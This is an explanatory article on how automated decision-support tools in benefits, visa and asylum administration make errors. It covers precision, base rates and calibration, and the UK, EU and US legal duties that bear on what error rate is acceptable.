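# Error tolerance in automated decision support for public administration and immigration

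## What automated decision support is and how it goes wrong

Automated decision support is software that sorts, scores, matches, searches or summarises cases for an official, who formally makes the decision. Benefit agencies, visa offices and asylum authorities use it largely to get through their caseloads. For example, the UK's post-Brexit settlement scheme for resident Europeans had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023, and software sorted them by complexity before caseworkers decided them (Palmiotto, *When Is a Decision Automated?*, 2024). Although the official makes the decision, the tool can determine which official opens a file, how closely they examine it and what they read first.

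From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a "streaming" tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, based partly on nationality. Officers gave applicants in the riskier levels more scrutiny. When campaigners went to court, the ministry answered that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. Palmiotto points out that applicants of certain nationalities still faced more refusals and longer waits. The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before any hearing.

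### Kinds of tool

The simplest tools run on fixed rules. Staff write down conditions, and the software applies them to every file in the same way. Canada handles work permit extensions like this: according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, software approves the eligibility part of routine applications, and an officer then checks whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. (The same list includes the electronic travel authorization, where officers' rules alone can carry some applications all the way to approval. That is more than decision support, and the border between the two is not tidy.)

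A learned system takes its rules from past cases. Developers give a machine-learning program a large number of finished files and their outcomes, and the program finds the combinations of recorded facts that best predict the outcome. It then produces a score or category for each new file. Canada's federal immigration department, IRCC, began doing this with online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018 and added every other country in January 2022, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that such a tool can estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. The tools approve eligibility in routine cases and pass the rest to officers; they never refuse anyone or recommend refusal. Such a model is trained to predict officers' past decisions, which are not quite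 the same as applicants' true eligibility.

Officials use some scoring tools to find suspects. Since 2019, the Home Office has used one to look for sham marriages by sorting couples who register to marry into green and red groups. A red rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days. Officials call this "triage", but Palmiotto prefers "automated suspicion" because "triage" also covers the harmless task of dividing work among staff.

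Matching tools compare records to check whether they belong to the same person or contradict each other. Cameras at East Midlands Airport have matched the faces of British passport holders since October 2026, according to *AI, Immigration And The Data-Driven Border State* (2026) by the law firm Withers. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, matched payment records against travel records to find people who still received Child Benefit after moving abroad. The National Audit Office examined the results in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

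Officials now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise and search text. The Home Office has piloted two such tools, Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) for interview transcripts and Asylum Policy Search (APS) for country information.

### Bugs, error rates and omissions

A fixed rule can fail because the program doesn't do what its programmers intended, which is a bug, or because it correctly applies a rule that the law does not support, which is a design fault. Meers describes a design fault in Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*. The software assigned wages to monthly periods by the date of payment, so when a weekend or bank holiday moved payday, it counted two paydays for some people in one period and none in another.

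In Australia, software that cancelled job seekers' payments was not updated when the law changed. Until April 2022, officials had to reduce or cancel the payments of job seekers who persistently missed their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion, so they had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding. The system kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024, and 964 people lost their income support, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The agencies' quality checks did not detect this.

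Failures of this sort can last for years and do great harm, but each has a definite cause. Once someone finds the faulty condition, programmers can correct it and the agency can, at least in principle, list everyone it affected. The Australian rule was wrong for everyone the new discretion applied to, so it makes little sense to give it an accuracy rate.

A learned system is different because it can make errors without any fault in its code. It works only from the facts on file. Suppose two visa applicants have the same age, nationality, income and travel history on record, but only one of them meets the conditions. Any score that depends only on those facts will be the same for both, so the tool gets one of them wrong whichever way it sorts them. Training finds the pattern with the least error on past files. Better data can separate more of these pairs, and a stricter or looser threshold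 can exchange one kind of error for another, but some pairs will usually remain, so the system will still have an error rate.

Learned rules and rules written by officers come from different sources, but the computer applies both mechanically. IRCC describes its learned rules as if-then statements that staff review beforehand and that the system cannot change on its own. These rules still have exceptions because they rest on correlations.

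Matching tools can link records that do not belong together or miss records that do, and faults in the records can cause further errors. The travel data in the Child Benefit exercise came mainly from information that passengers give before a journey, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. HMRC knew this and that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries.

A language model that summarises a transcript may write something the transcript does not support (a "hallucination") or leave out something that matters. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reader who checks each sentence of the summary against the transcript may find them all supported. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary may have factual support throughout and still lack a condition or qualification that the meaning depends on. For example, an asylum summary might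 correctly state that the police released the applicant but omit that he had to report to them every week afterwards. An officer who relies on that summary may misjudge the danger of sending him home.

Most of the measurements come from medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. The gap was smaller in another evaluation it cites, where 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

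Automated checks can miss errors, especially omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of medical notes, one clean and one with a single planted error, and tested whether a second language model would score the flawed note lower, which would happen half the time by chance. Across eight designs, the checkers succeeded in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Results improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. In an earlier study cited in the paper, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so this weakness may mainly affect machine checkers.

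The evidence is thinner for asylum. Specialists withheld 9% of the ACS pilot's summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, but the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) does not give separate figures for the two faults. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, argues that summarising an asylum case necessarily involves omission and selection. That is true of human summaries too. The omissions that matter are those that affect the outcome, and someone has to know the whole transcript to recognise them.

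### Measuring the errors

A *wrongful refusal* denies someone who is entitled, and a *wrongful grant* approves someone who is not. Both are errors in the decision, whereas a tool that only marks files makes its errors before the decision. A *false flag* marks a case as suspect when nothing is wrong with it. It becomes a wrongful refusal only if the official accepts it, but it can harm the person before then. HMRC, for example, suspended Child Benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry.

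The *base rate* is the share of all cases that have the feature the tool looks for, and *precision* is the share of flagged cases that have it.

An imaginary visa office receives 100,000 applications a year, 5% of them from ineligible people. Its tool flags 90% of the ineligible applicants and 10% of the eligible ones for closer examination.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
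| Eligible | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 14,000 | 86,000 | 100,000 |

The tool correctly flags 4,500 applications and correctly leaves 85,500 unflagged, so it is right about 90,000 of the 100,000 applications, an accuracy of 90%. But only 4,500 of its 14,000 flags are correct, a precision of 32%. The other 68% of the people it flags are wrongly marked as suspect.

Both figures are correct. The accuracy figure owes most of its size to the 85,500 eligible people whom the tool left alone, which is not a great achievement when 95% of applicants are eligible to begin with. (A tool that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate in this office, and useless.) The low precision comes from the base rate. Ten per cent of a very large group is more people than ninety per cent of a small one. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of ineligible applicants whom the tool flags and *f* the share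 of eligible applicants whom it flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

With the same *s* and *f*, precision would be 90% in an office where half the applicants were ineligible, but about 8% in one where one in a hundred was. A vendor's test results from one caseload are therefore of little use for estimating precision in another without the base rates for both.

The outcome for applicants then depends on the officers. If they approve every unflagged application, the 500 missed cases become wrongful grants. If they uphold one false flag in ten, they wrongly refuse 950 eligible people.

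Real tools have done about as badly as the imaginary one. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, used an automated system to pick out Housing Benefit claims for review. Two-thirds of the claims it flagged as potentially high risk over three years were legitimate, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). But DWP had justified the rollout with a pilot in which two of every three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024).

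That reversal also illustrates *calibration*, the match between a score and what happens. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases it rates as 70% likely to be wrong are wrong. An official who learned from the pilot that "high risk" meant a two-in-three chance of a wrong payment would have been about twice as confident as the later results warranted.

Precision fell in the Child Benefit exercise too. The National Audit Office calculated that HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated in the first rollout as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The auditors warn that the stages are hard to compare, because by the rollout HMRC had dropped an early check of payroll records and the data reached back five years instead of one. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents during the rollout. If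 so, part of the fall came from how HMRC established the right answer, not from the matching. A precision figure therefore depends on the quality of the *ground truth*, the correct answer against which someone marks the output.

### The person and the rate

An official who decides a woman's visa application owes her a correct decision. The tool's developer can promise that a certain share of outputs will be correct over many applications, but no share below 100% guarantees that the output on her file is correct. Although she is either eligible or not, the probability that the output is correct depends on the group in which she is counted. In the imaginary office, the tool is correct for 90% of all applicants, 32% of flagged applicants, and some other percentage of flagged applicants with her nationality and income.

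A programme can save money overall and still get individual cases wrong. HMRC's work on Child Benefit fraud and error is meant to secure what the National Audit Office calls "the right payment to the right person at the right time". The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million before costs, but 59% of the matches investigated either concerned people who were eligible or were dropped because payroll records showed work in the UK.

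Officials also make mistakes, so human decisions have an error rate too, whether or not anybody has measured it. An error rate above zero is therefore not enough reason to reject a tool. But a learned score still does a different job from an official, because it is based on how people with records similar to the applicant's tended to fare, while an official can respond to a fact in the applicant's file that no earlier file contained.

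### Repeated and scattered errors

Errors also differ in how they fall across cases. Two officers can review the same evidence and come to entirely different conclusions, as Guirguis notes in *Immigrants vs. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A scoring or matching tool treats identical records identically, so whatever it gets wrong once it gets wrong for everyone whose record has the same feature. (A language model's wording can vary from one run to the next, but a weakness for a certain kind of testimony will still show up in file after file.)

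Suppose 1,000 of the eligible applicants in the imaginary office are paid in cash. If many officers each wrongly doubt one in ten of these applicants, independently of one another, they will doubt about 100 of the 1,000, and anyone who applies again has a nine-in-ten chance of not being doubted. If the tool treats cash wages as a warning sign, it may flag all 1,000, and flag them again next year. The office's overall figures may not reveal this, because those 1,000 people would be only part of its 9,500 false flags.

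Officers' errors are only partly independent, because officers share training, guidance and country reports, and sometimes prejudices. A tool that learns from their decisions can then apply a common leaning to every case.

The Child Benefit exercise repeated the same error for people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland. They crossed a land border that the flight data did not cover, so the matching showed a departure and no return, and flagged them as possibly living abroad. HMRC's decision to drop the early payroll check made it more likely that these people would lose their payments while they proved where they lived. But because the errors had one source, HMRC could address them together, and it excluded Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland from the second rollout in March 2026.

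## Find out how much accuracy the law requires

Legislators and judges rarely set a permitted error rate. In Britain, the European Union and the United States, they have mostly regulated how officials reach decisions, including what evidence officials must consider and how much they must find out about their own methods. Someone who has to approve a tool can work out from these duties which errors the law excuses.

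Where legislation does contain a percentage, it may measure something other than required accuracy. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024), which sets the European Union's common asylum procedure, officials fast-track an application if no more than 20% of decisions on people of the applicant's nationality granted protection in the latest yearly figures. There are exceptions, for instance when conditions in the country have changed significantly. The 20% is a base rate that affects how quickly officials handle an application. It does not set an acceptable error rate, and the regulation still requires officials to examine every application individually, objectively and impartially.

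### The duty to consider everything material

Nalliah Karanakaran, a young Tamil from northern Sri Lanka, fled to Britain in 1995. Soldiers had killed three of his uncles, and the Tamil Tigers had abducted two of his friends. An adjudicator believed him but decided he could live safely in Colombo, the capital. On appeal he submitted opinions from four academics who knew the country. The tribunal considered their points one by one and dismissed each as too speculative or insufficient to make his return unduly harsh.

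In *Karanakaran v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2000), the Court of Appeal sent the case back to a tribunal with different members. Lord Justice Sedley explained that civil courts treat anything that probably happened as if it had definitely happened, which he called a "pragmatic legal fiction". Asylum officials may not use that fiction to discard evidence piece by piece. "No probabilistic cut-off operates here", he wrote. Officials must weigh everything that could bear on the claim and give it the weight it deserves, even if that weight is small.

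Suppose a claim rests on three independent reports, each 40% likely to be true, and any one of them would put the applicant in danger if true. The chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. An official who discards each report because it is probably false would find no danger. Sedley quoted an Australian judge, Justice Kirby, who held that decision-makers must return at the end to the question "What if I am wrong?"

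A summarising tool can apply this kind of cut-off before the official has seen anything. If it drops a detail that looks minor, the official can't give that detail any weight. *Karanakaran* doesn't forbid summaries, but nothing in it suggests that officials may overlook a small percentage of the material evidence.

Parliament has since put a cut-off back into part of the test. Three barristers set out the current rules in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, an applicant must first show on the balance of probabilities that she fears persecution and has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that could cause that fear. The official then considers whether there is a reasonable likelihood that she would be persecuted if she returned. The Immigration Rules still require officials to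 consider all the relevant facts at both stages.

### The duty to find out

A second British duty, the Tameside duty, concerns the authority's decision to use the tool at all. It comes from a 1976 case over grammar schools, which Tameside council won against the Education Secretary. The House of Lords held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the question correctly. The public body ordinarily chooses how far to inquire, and a court intervenes only if that choice was unreasonable.

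An authority must learn enough about a decision support tool's accuracy to decide rationally whether to use it. An authority that has measured a 3% error rate and can explain why it accepts that rate may be in a stronger legal position than one whose tool has a 1% error rate that nobody has measured.

The Court of Appeal reached a similar result under equality law in 2020, when Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The judges held that the force had not done enough to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias, partly because the manufacturer kept details of the training data confidential. They did not find that the software was biased. A vendor's assurance is not enough to meet the standard that courts now apply, as quoted by Chatham House, a British policy institute: public bodies must "satisfy themselves that everything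 reasonable" has been done to prevent unlawful bias.

Data protection law comes closer to requiring correctness in each case. Article 5(1)(d) of the UK GDPR, the main data protection statute, requires personal data to be accurate, and the Data Protection Act 2018 defines "inaccurate" as incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact. Because the definition includes "misleading", a summary that leaves out an applicant's weekly reporting to the police could be inaccurate in law even if every sentence in it is true.

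This duty attaches to the record about one person. If a tool writes 99 accurate summaries and one false one, the hundredth applicant still has a false record. But the same article requires whoever holds the data to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data, and that wording would be pointless if the drafters had assumed that errors never occur. (Scores are harder to classify. "This application has a 70% chance of being ineligible" is not obviously a false statement about an applicant who turns out to be eligible.)

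### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

The barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson applied these duties to ACS and APS, the Home Office's tools for summarising interviews and searching country information. Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, commissioned their opinion and published it in March 2026. The opinion is legal advice based on public information, not a court judgment.

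They accept that there is no agreed benchmark for how accurate such a tool must be. They call the pilot's 9% rate of inaccurate summaries "worryingly high" but don't propose an acceptable rate. Their case rests mainly on what the Home Office did to learn about the tools and on what officials do with the output.

On the *Tameside* duty, they argue that asylum decisions call for more than the usual degree of inquiry because a mistake can send someone to torture or death. In their view, the Home Office risks acting unlawfully unless it

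- measures how often each tool produces inaccurate output,
- assesses whether the tools make asylum decisions worse,
- tests for bias and discrimination,
- considers whether something other than these tools would save as much time, and
- keeps monitoring all of this after the rollout.

The fourth item is easy to overlook. The barristers suggest, for example, a tool that lists which paragraphs of a transcript mention torture. The official would then read the applicant's own words in those paragraphs, so the tool couldn't misreport them, though it could still miss a relevant paragraph.

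An official who relies on a summary without fully examining the transcript may never see a relevant fact, and so breach the duty to consider everything material. The official may also rely on a false fact. British courts can set aside a decision for a mistake of fact if, roughly, the mistake is objectively verifiable, the applicant was not responsible for it, and it played a material part in the reasoning. This test excludes many of the mistakes a summariser might make. For example, a wrong date for a bus journey will usually be harmless, unless the official uses it to conclude that the applicant is lying.

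The barristers also rely on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. Before removing someone who may face such treatment, a state must assess the risk independently and rigorously. They say that leaving the decision to AI could not satisfy this duty, but they don't regard the use of AI within the process as necessarily incompatible with it. The outcome would depend on the safeguards, including a robust appeals process. (They make a further argument about applicants' right to know that officials are using the tools.)

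The Home Office maintains that officials make the decisions and that the tools "do not, and cannot" replace any part of the decision-making process. In reply to a freedom of information request, it added that decision-makers must still review the full transcript even when they have the summary.

That is a good answer if officials really do review it. The barristers say that no legal issue arises when an official uses the summary as an aid and also properly considers the whole of the source material. But they doubt that officials could save time while still reading everything carefully, so they suspect that officials rely on the summaries to a material extent.

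The objection has force but isn't conclusive, because a summary could still save time after an official has read the whole transcript, by helping them find a passage again or draft the decision letter. The disagreement is therefore about what officials do, and neither the statement of policy nor the barristers' inference settles it. The Home Office could settle much of it with records of whether officials opened the transcript and for how long, though an open document is only weak evidence that someone read it.

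### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not apply to the Home Office, but it is the most detailed legislation on the accuracy of such tools. Its Annex III lists "high-risk" uses. These include tools that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing how reliable the evidence is, and tools that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits.

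Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy for its purpose and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, usually the developer, must state the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum, so a provider could meet the duty to state a figure by declaring 85%, and someone would still have to judge whether 85% was appropriate for, say, asylum interviews. A single figure can also leave out a lot, as the imaginary visa office's 90% did.

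Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and disregard or override the output. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But the Act lets Union or national law waive this rule in migration, border control and asylum where the legislator considers it disproportionate.

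Some tools on the Annex III list can be exempt from these duties. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, which a tool that scores applicants would normally do. The developer of a summariser has more room to argue for the exception, because it could describe summarising as preparation. But a regulator would have good reason to resist that description, since the summary may determine which facts the official notices.

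These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The new dates are as follows.

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including asylum, visas and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Such systems already in use before that date, if their design then changes significantly | From the change |
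| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if their design does not change | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Components of the EU's large migration and border databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

An asylum office that installs a tool in early 2027 and does not change its design could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 15 applies. In the meantime, the office must still follow other laws, including the duty to examine each application individually.

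One of the July 2026 amendments allows authorities that use high-risk systems, not only the companies that supply them, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes accuracy easier to investigate, because without such data an authority may be unable to tell whether its wrongful refusals fall mainly on one group.

### The Court of Justice on false matches

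The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered actual error figures in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights organisation's challenge to a system for screening airline passengers. Airlines give the police their passengers' booking data, and software compares these data with databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals.

The judges noted that individual review had shown at least five out of every six people identified by the automated processing in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. The precision was therefore at most 17%, about half that of the imaginary visa office's tool. The judges accepted that so many false matches limited the system's suitability, but they did not strike it down for that reason. They held that the system depended on people checking the results to work properly.

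The Court had already insisted on such checks in 2017, when it reviewed a planned agreement on passenger data with Canada. According to Chatham House, it required someone to re-examine each positive result individually, by non-automated means, before any measure could adversely affect the passenger. *Ligue des droits humains* added that states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for the check, and that authorities must prefer the reviewer's result when the reviewer and the software disagree. The authorities must also keep revising the criteria to reduce false matches as far as possible.

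The Court did not decide how many false matches would be too many, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, pointed out. A vendor therefore shouldn't cite the judgment as general approval for a precision of 17%. The judges were considering threats of terrorism and serious crime, and a system in which a reviewer was supposed to catch false matches. A benefit office that stops payments as soon as its software flags a case could not rely on the same reasoning, because the harm comes before the review.

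The judgment also limits machine learning. The directive on passenger data requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that it may be impossible to understand why an opaque system produced a match. The reviewer would then have little basis for checking the match, and the passenger would struggle to challenge it in court.

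How far this applies beyond passenger data is debatable. The objection to self-changing criteria would not apply to a tool like Canada's, which can't alter its own rules. The objection to opacity might still apply to a large language model, even one that no longer changes, because nobody can tell from inspecting it why it left a particular sentence out of a summary.

### Weighing errors in the United States

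American constitutional law makes the error rate an explicit part of the test. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether officials could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him an oral hearing. The Court weighed three things:

1. the private interest at stake,
2. the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly deprive someone of it, together with the probable value of additional safeguards, and
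3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because the Court thought written medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for the decision, and he could have a full hearing afterwards. It contrasted his case with welfare claims, in which the credibility of witnesses is often critical. Credibility is often critical in asylum interviews too.

The imaginary visa office shows how the weighing might go. Suppose its officers refuse all 4,500 ineligible applicants whom the tool flags, and also wrongly refuse 950 eligible ones. A second officer could re-read all 5,450 refusals at $100 each, for $545,000. If this rescued half of the wrongly refused applicants, or 475 people, the office would spend about $1,150 on each. That looks cheap if the alternative is a lost job or a missed funeral, and perhaps less so if it is a postponed holiday. (The Court did not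 reduce its test to a formula, and some of the interests at stake have no obvious price. Nor could most real visa applicants use the test, because foreigners abroad who seek a first admission generally have no due process rights over their applications.)

Eldridge's case also involved an early dispute about which cases to count when calculating an error rate. According to the figures before the Court, officials' decisions were reversed in 58.6% of the cases that claimants pursued to a late stage of appeal, but in only 3.3% of all cases. The majority remarked that statistics alone rarely measure fairness well. It also held that procedures should be based on the risk of error in typical cases, not in rare exceptions. That is about as close as a supreme court has come to accepting that a lawful system will get some individual cases wrong.

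In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, the legal scholar Coglianese concludes that neither due process nor the other main doctrines of American public law categorically bar government from using machine learning. He argues that machine learning should be compared with human officials, who are also biased and inscrutable at times, rather than with an ideal decision-maker. This framing is sound under *Mathews*, but it supports using a particular tool only if someone has shown that the tool makes fewer or less harmful errors than the officials do.

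### Does the law demand near-perfect accuracy?

Some opponents of these tools would say that the law requires very high accuracy, at least in asylum cases. The Refugee Convention forbids states from returning refugees to places where their life or freedom would be threatened (*non-refoulement*). Article 3 of the European Convention is absolute, so a state can't justify returning someone to torture by citing the savings or the small number of people affected. British judges have held that asylum decisions call for "the most rigorous examination", and that officials must show in their reasons that they properly considered "every factor which might tell in favour of an applicant".

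For one type of decision, the law comes close to requiring certainty. The Home Office can certify a claim as manifestly unfounded, which restricts the right to appeal from within the country. Mental Health Law Online's *R (Razgar) v SSHD* (2003) summarises the Court of Appeal's ruling that the claim must be bound to fail, not just very likely to fail. A tool that correctly predicted failure in 95% of such cases would not justify certifying any of them, because its prediction shows only that failure is very likely.

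Every standard of proof distributes mistakes in some way. The civil standard treats errors in both directions as about equally bad. In asylum law, the House of Lords chose a lower standard, a "reasonable degree of likelihood" of future persecution, in *Sivakumaran* (1988). It drew on an earlier extradition case in which Lord Diplock reasoned that graver consequences justify a lower threshold. The judges knew that a lower threshold protects some people who would have come to no harm, and accepted this so that fewer people would be sent into danger.

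The lower standard also makes ordinary accuracy a poor guide. The US Supreme Court observed in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that even someone with a 10% chance of persecution could have a well-founded fear. If a thousand applicants each face that chance, a tool that predicts "no persecution" for all of them will be correct in about 900 cases, yet a refusal based on its prediction could be wrong in law in all thousand. Kinchin (2024), in *The Human in the Feedback Loop*, warns that predictive tools could raise the standard of proof in this way without anyone deciding to raise it. She adds that data on displaced people are usually thin, and that a tool trained on past data is poorly suited to a test of future risk.

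Courts may also consider base rates, meaning how common something is, when they decide whether it is probably true. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), Lord Hoffmann observed that it takes stronger evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was probably a lioness than that it was probably an Alsatian. This doesn't entitle an official to refuse a particular applicant because most people of her nationality fail.

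Judicial deference leaves further room for error. When British judges review whether a decision was reasonable, they usually consider whether it fell within the range open to the official, so a decision that the judge thinks mistaken may stand. In *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that a policy is unlawful if it directs officials to act contrary to the law, and that this test does not depend on a statistical analysis of how often officials might go wrong. However, the barristers who advised Open Rights Group cite the same judgment for the rule that an authority must not adopt a policy that exposes people to a significant risk of treatment contrary to Article 3, though no figure defines "significant".

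Finally, Parliament gave refused asylum seekers a right of appeal to an independent tribunal, which suggests it did not expect officials to be right every time.

A right of appeal can support either side, though, because it shows that lawmakers expect mistakes but also exists to correct them. No tribunal would dismiss a good appeal because the Home Office's error rate was within its target. The law can therefore allow a system to make some mistakes without requiring anyone to accept a mistake in their own case just because the system makes few.

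### Right outcomes from unlawful processes

A wrong outcome is not always unlawful, and an unlawful process can produce the right outcome.

| | Right outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful process** | The official reads everything and refuses someone who is not entitled | The official reads everything and reasonably refuses someone whose crucial document surfaces a year later |
| **Unlawful process** | The official reads only a summary that omits material evidence, and refuses someone who is not entitled | The official reads only that summary, and refuses someone who is entitled |

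The judges in *Karanakaran* found that the tribunal had approached the evidence wrongly. They did not find that Karanakaran was a refugee, and another tribunal had to consider his case from the start.

A tool can be right for legally irrelevant reasons. Kinchin describes a program that predicted, with 75% accuracy on average, whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. It learned from the words in the case files, and "Chechen Republic" was an important sign of a violation, while "Bosnia and Herzegovina" was a sign of no violation. A judge who decided a case on that basis would be acting unlawfully even if the answer was correct.

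Under English law, the High Court must normally refuse a remedy in judicial review if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. An authority might use evidence of a tool's accuracy to argue this, but the evidence would have to concern the applicant's own case. If the tool's summary left out a paragraph, for example, a low error rate across the caseload wouldn't establish how an official who had read that paragraph would have decided.

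The type of legal challenge available also matters. A tribunal that hears an asylum appeal can decide for itself whether the applicant needs protection, so it can correct the outcome. Someone refused an ordinary visit visa usually has no such appeal and can only ask a court to review how the official decided. If the official followed a lawful process and reached a reasonable but mistaken conclusion, the refusal stands.

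Accuracy tests can therefore miss unlawful decisions. The Home Office appears to have judged whether its asylum tools affected the quality of decisions by comparing the proportion of each outcome with and without the tools. The barristers call this inadequate because it doesn't show whether the tools identified the material facts. The proportions could also match if the tools caused as many wrongful grants as wrongful refusals.

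## Measure how often human officers get decisions wrong

A tool that leads officials to the wrong decision in 5% of cases would help an office where they already err in 10% of cases and harm one where they err in 2%. The *human baseline* is the officials' error rate on the same task without the tool. An authority that hasn't measured it can't tell whether the tool would help or harm.

The human error rate used as a baseline must come from the same task that the tool performs. A summarising tool does the job of an official's own notes, so its testers should compare its omissions with the omissions in those notes, rather than with the share of asylum decisions that officials get wrong.

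### Why the right answer is hard to find

In principle, someone draws finished cases at random, works out the right answer in each and counts those that officials got wrong. The middle step is the hard one. For some tasks the answer turns up by itself, as when a defendant released before trial either comes to court or doesn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts, and chose that field partly because its outcomes are so clear. The legal correctness of an opinion, they note, is intrinsically difficult to measure. (Even in their field, nobody learns whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court.)

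An asylum official must judge a future risk. If the official grants protection, the applicant stays, and nobody finds out what would have happened to her at home. If the official refuses and she returns home and comes to no harm, the refusal could still have been wrong, because asylum cases use a lower standard of proof. Even a complete record of what later happened to every applicant therefore wouldn't show which decisions were correct.

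Authorities estimate how often officers are wrong by comparing their decisions with a second human judgment. An experienced colleague reassesses the file, a tribunal hears an appeal, or another body assesses the person again. This measures how often the second assessor disagrees with the first, which is useful if the second has more time, skill or evidence, although the second can also be wrong.

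Re-marking gives the authority the most control. A few precautions make a large difference to the result:

1. Draw the cases at random from all decisions, including grants, which applicants have no reason to appeal.
2. Hide the original outcome from the markers as far as possible, since they may otherwise go along with it.
3. Give some files to two markers separately, and count how often they disagree.
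4. Record wrong outcomes apart from careless work, and wrongful refusals apart from wrongful grants.
5. Note whether the official used an AI tool on the case.

If officials err in about 6% of cases, a random sample of about 2,200 decisions will usually measure the rate to within one percentage point.

### The Home Office's quality scores

The UK's borders inspector published unusually detailed figures of this kind in June 2026. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports how Home Office staff marked 3,040 asylum decisions between November 2024 and October 2025. The decisions came from routine sampling in the main casework units for adults.

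The markers distinguish three types of error. A minor error would not affect the outcome, and a significant error is a serious weakness or omission. A critical error, which the Home Office also calls a "fail" error, means that nobody can safely rely on the outcome. The errors determine a score from 1 to 5.

| Score | What the marker found | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| QS1 | Less than 20% minor errors | 1,174 | 39% |
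| QS2 | 20% or more minor errors | 456 | 15% |
| QS3 | At least one significant error | 687 | 23% |
| QS4 | At least one critical error, but the outcome is probably correct | 537 | 18% |
| QS5 | At least one critical error, and either the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | 186 | 6% |

The Home Office counts QS1 and QS2 as satisfactory and wants at least 75% of decisions to reach that standard, but only 54% did. Another 40% were unsatisfactory but had the correct outcome, and 6% were unsatisfactory and had the wrong outcome.

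A different sample of 3,040 would have given a slightly different result. The usual formula for a 95% interval, where *p* is the share found and *n* the size of the sample, is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 186 wrong decisions out of 3,040, *p* is 6.1% and the interval runs from about 5.3% to 7.0%. This narrow interval accounts only for sampling error, and most of the uncertainty in the baseline comes from other sources.

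Some of the uncertainty about wrong outcomes comes from the marking scale. Markers found a critical error in 723 decisions, or 24%, but judged the outcome probably correct in 537 of them. If they were mistaken about one in five of those 537, the share of wrong outcomes would be 9.6%. Conversely, some QS5 decisions may have had the right outcome and failed only on a special policy. The published scores also don't separate wrongful grants from wrongful refusals.

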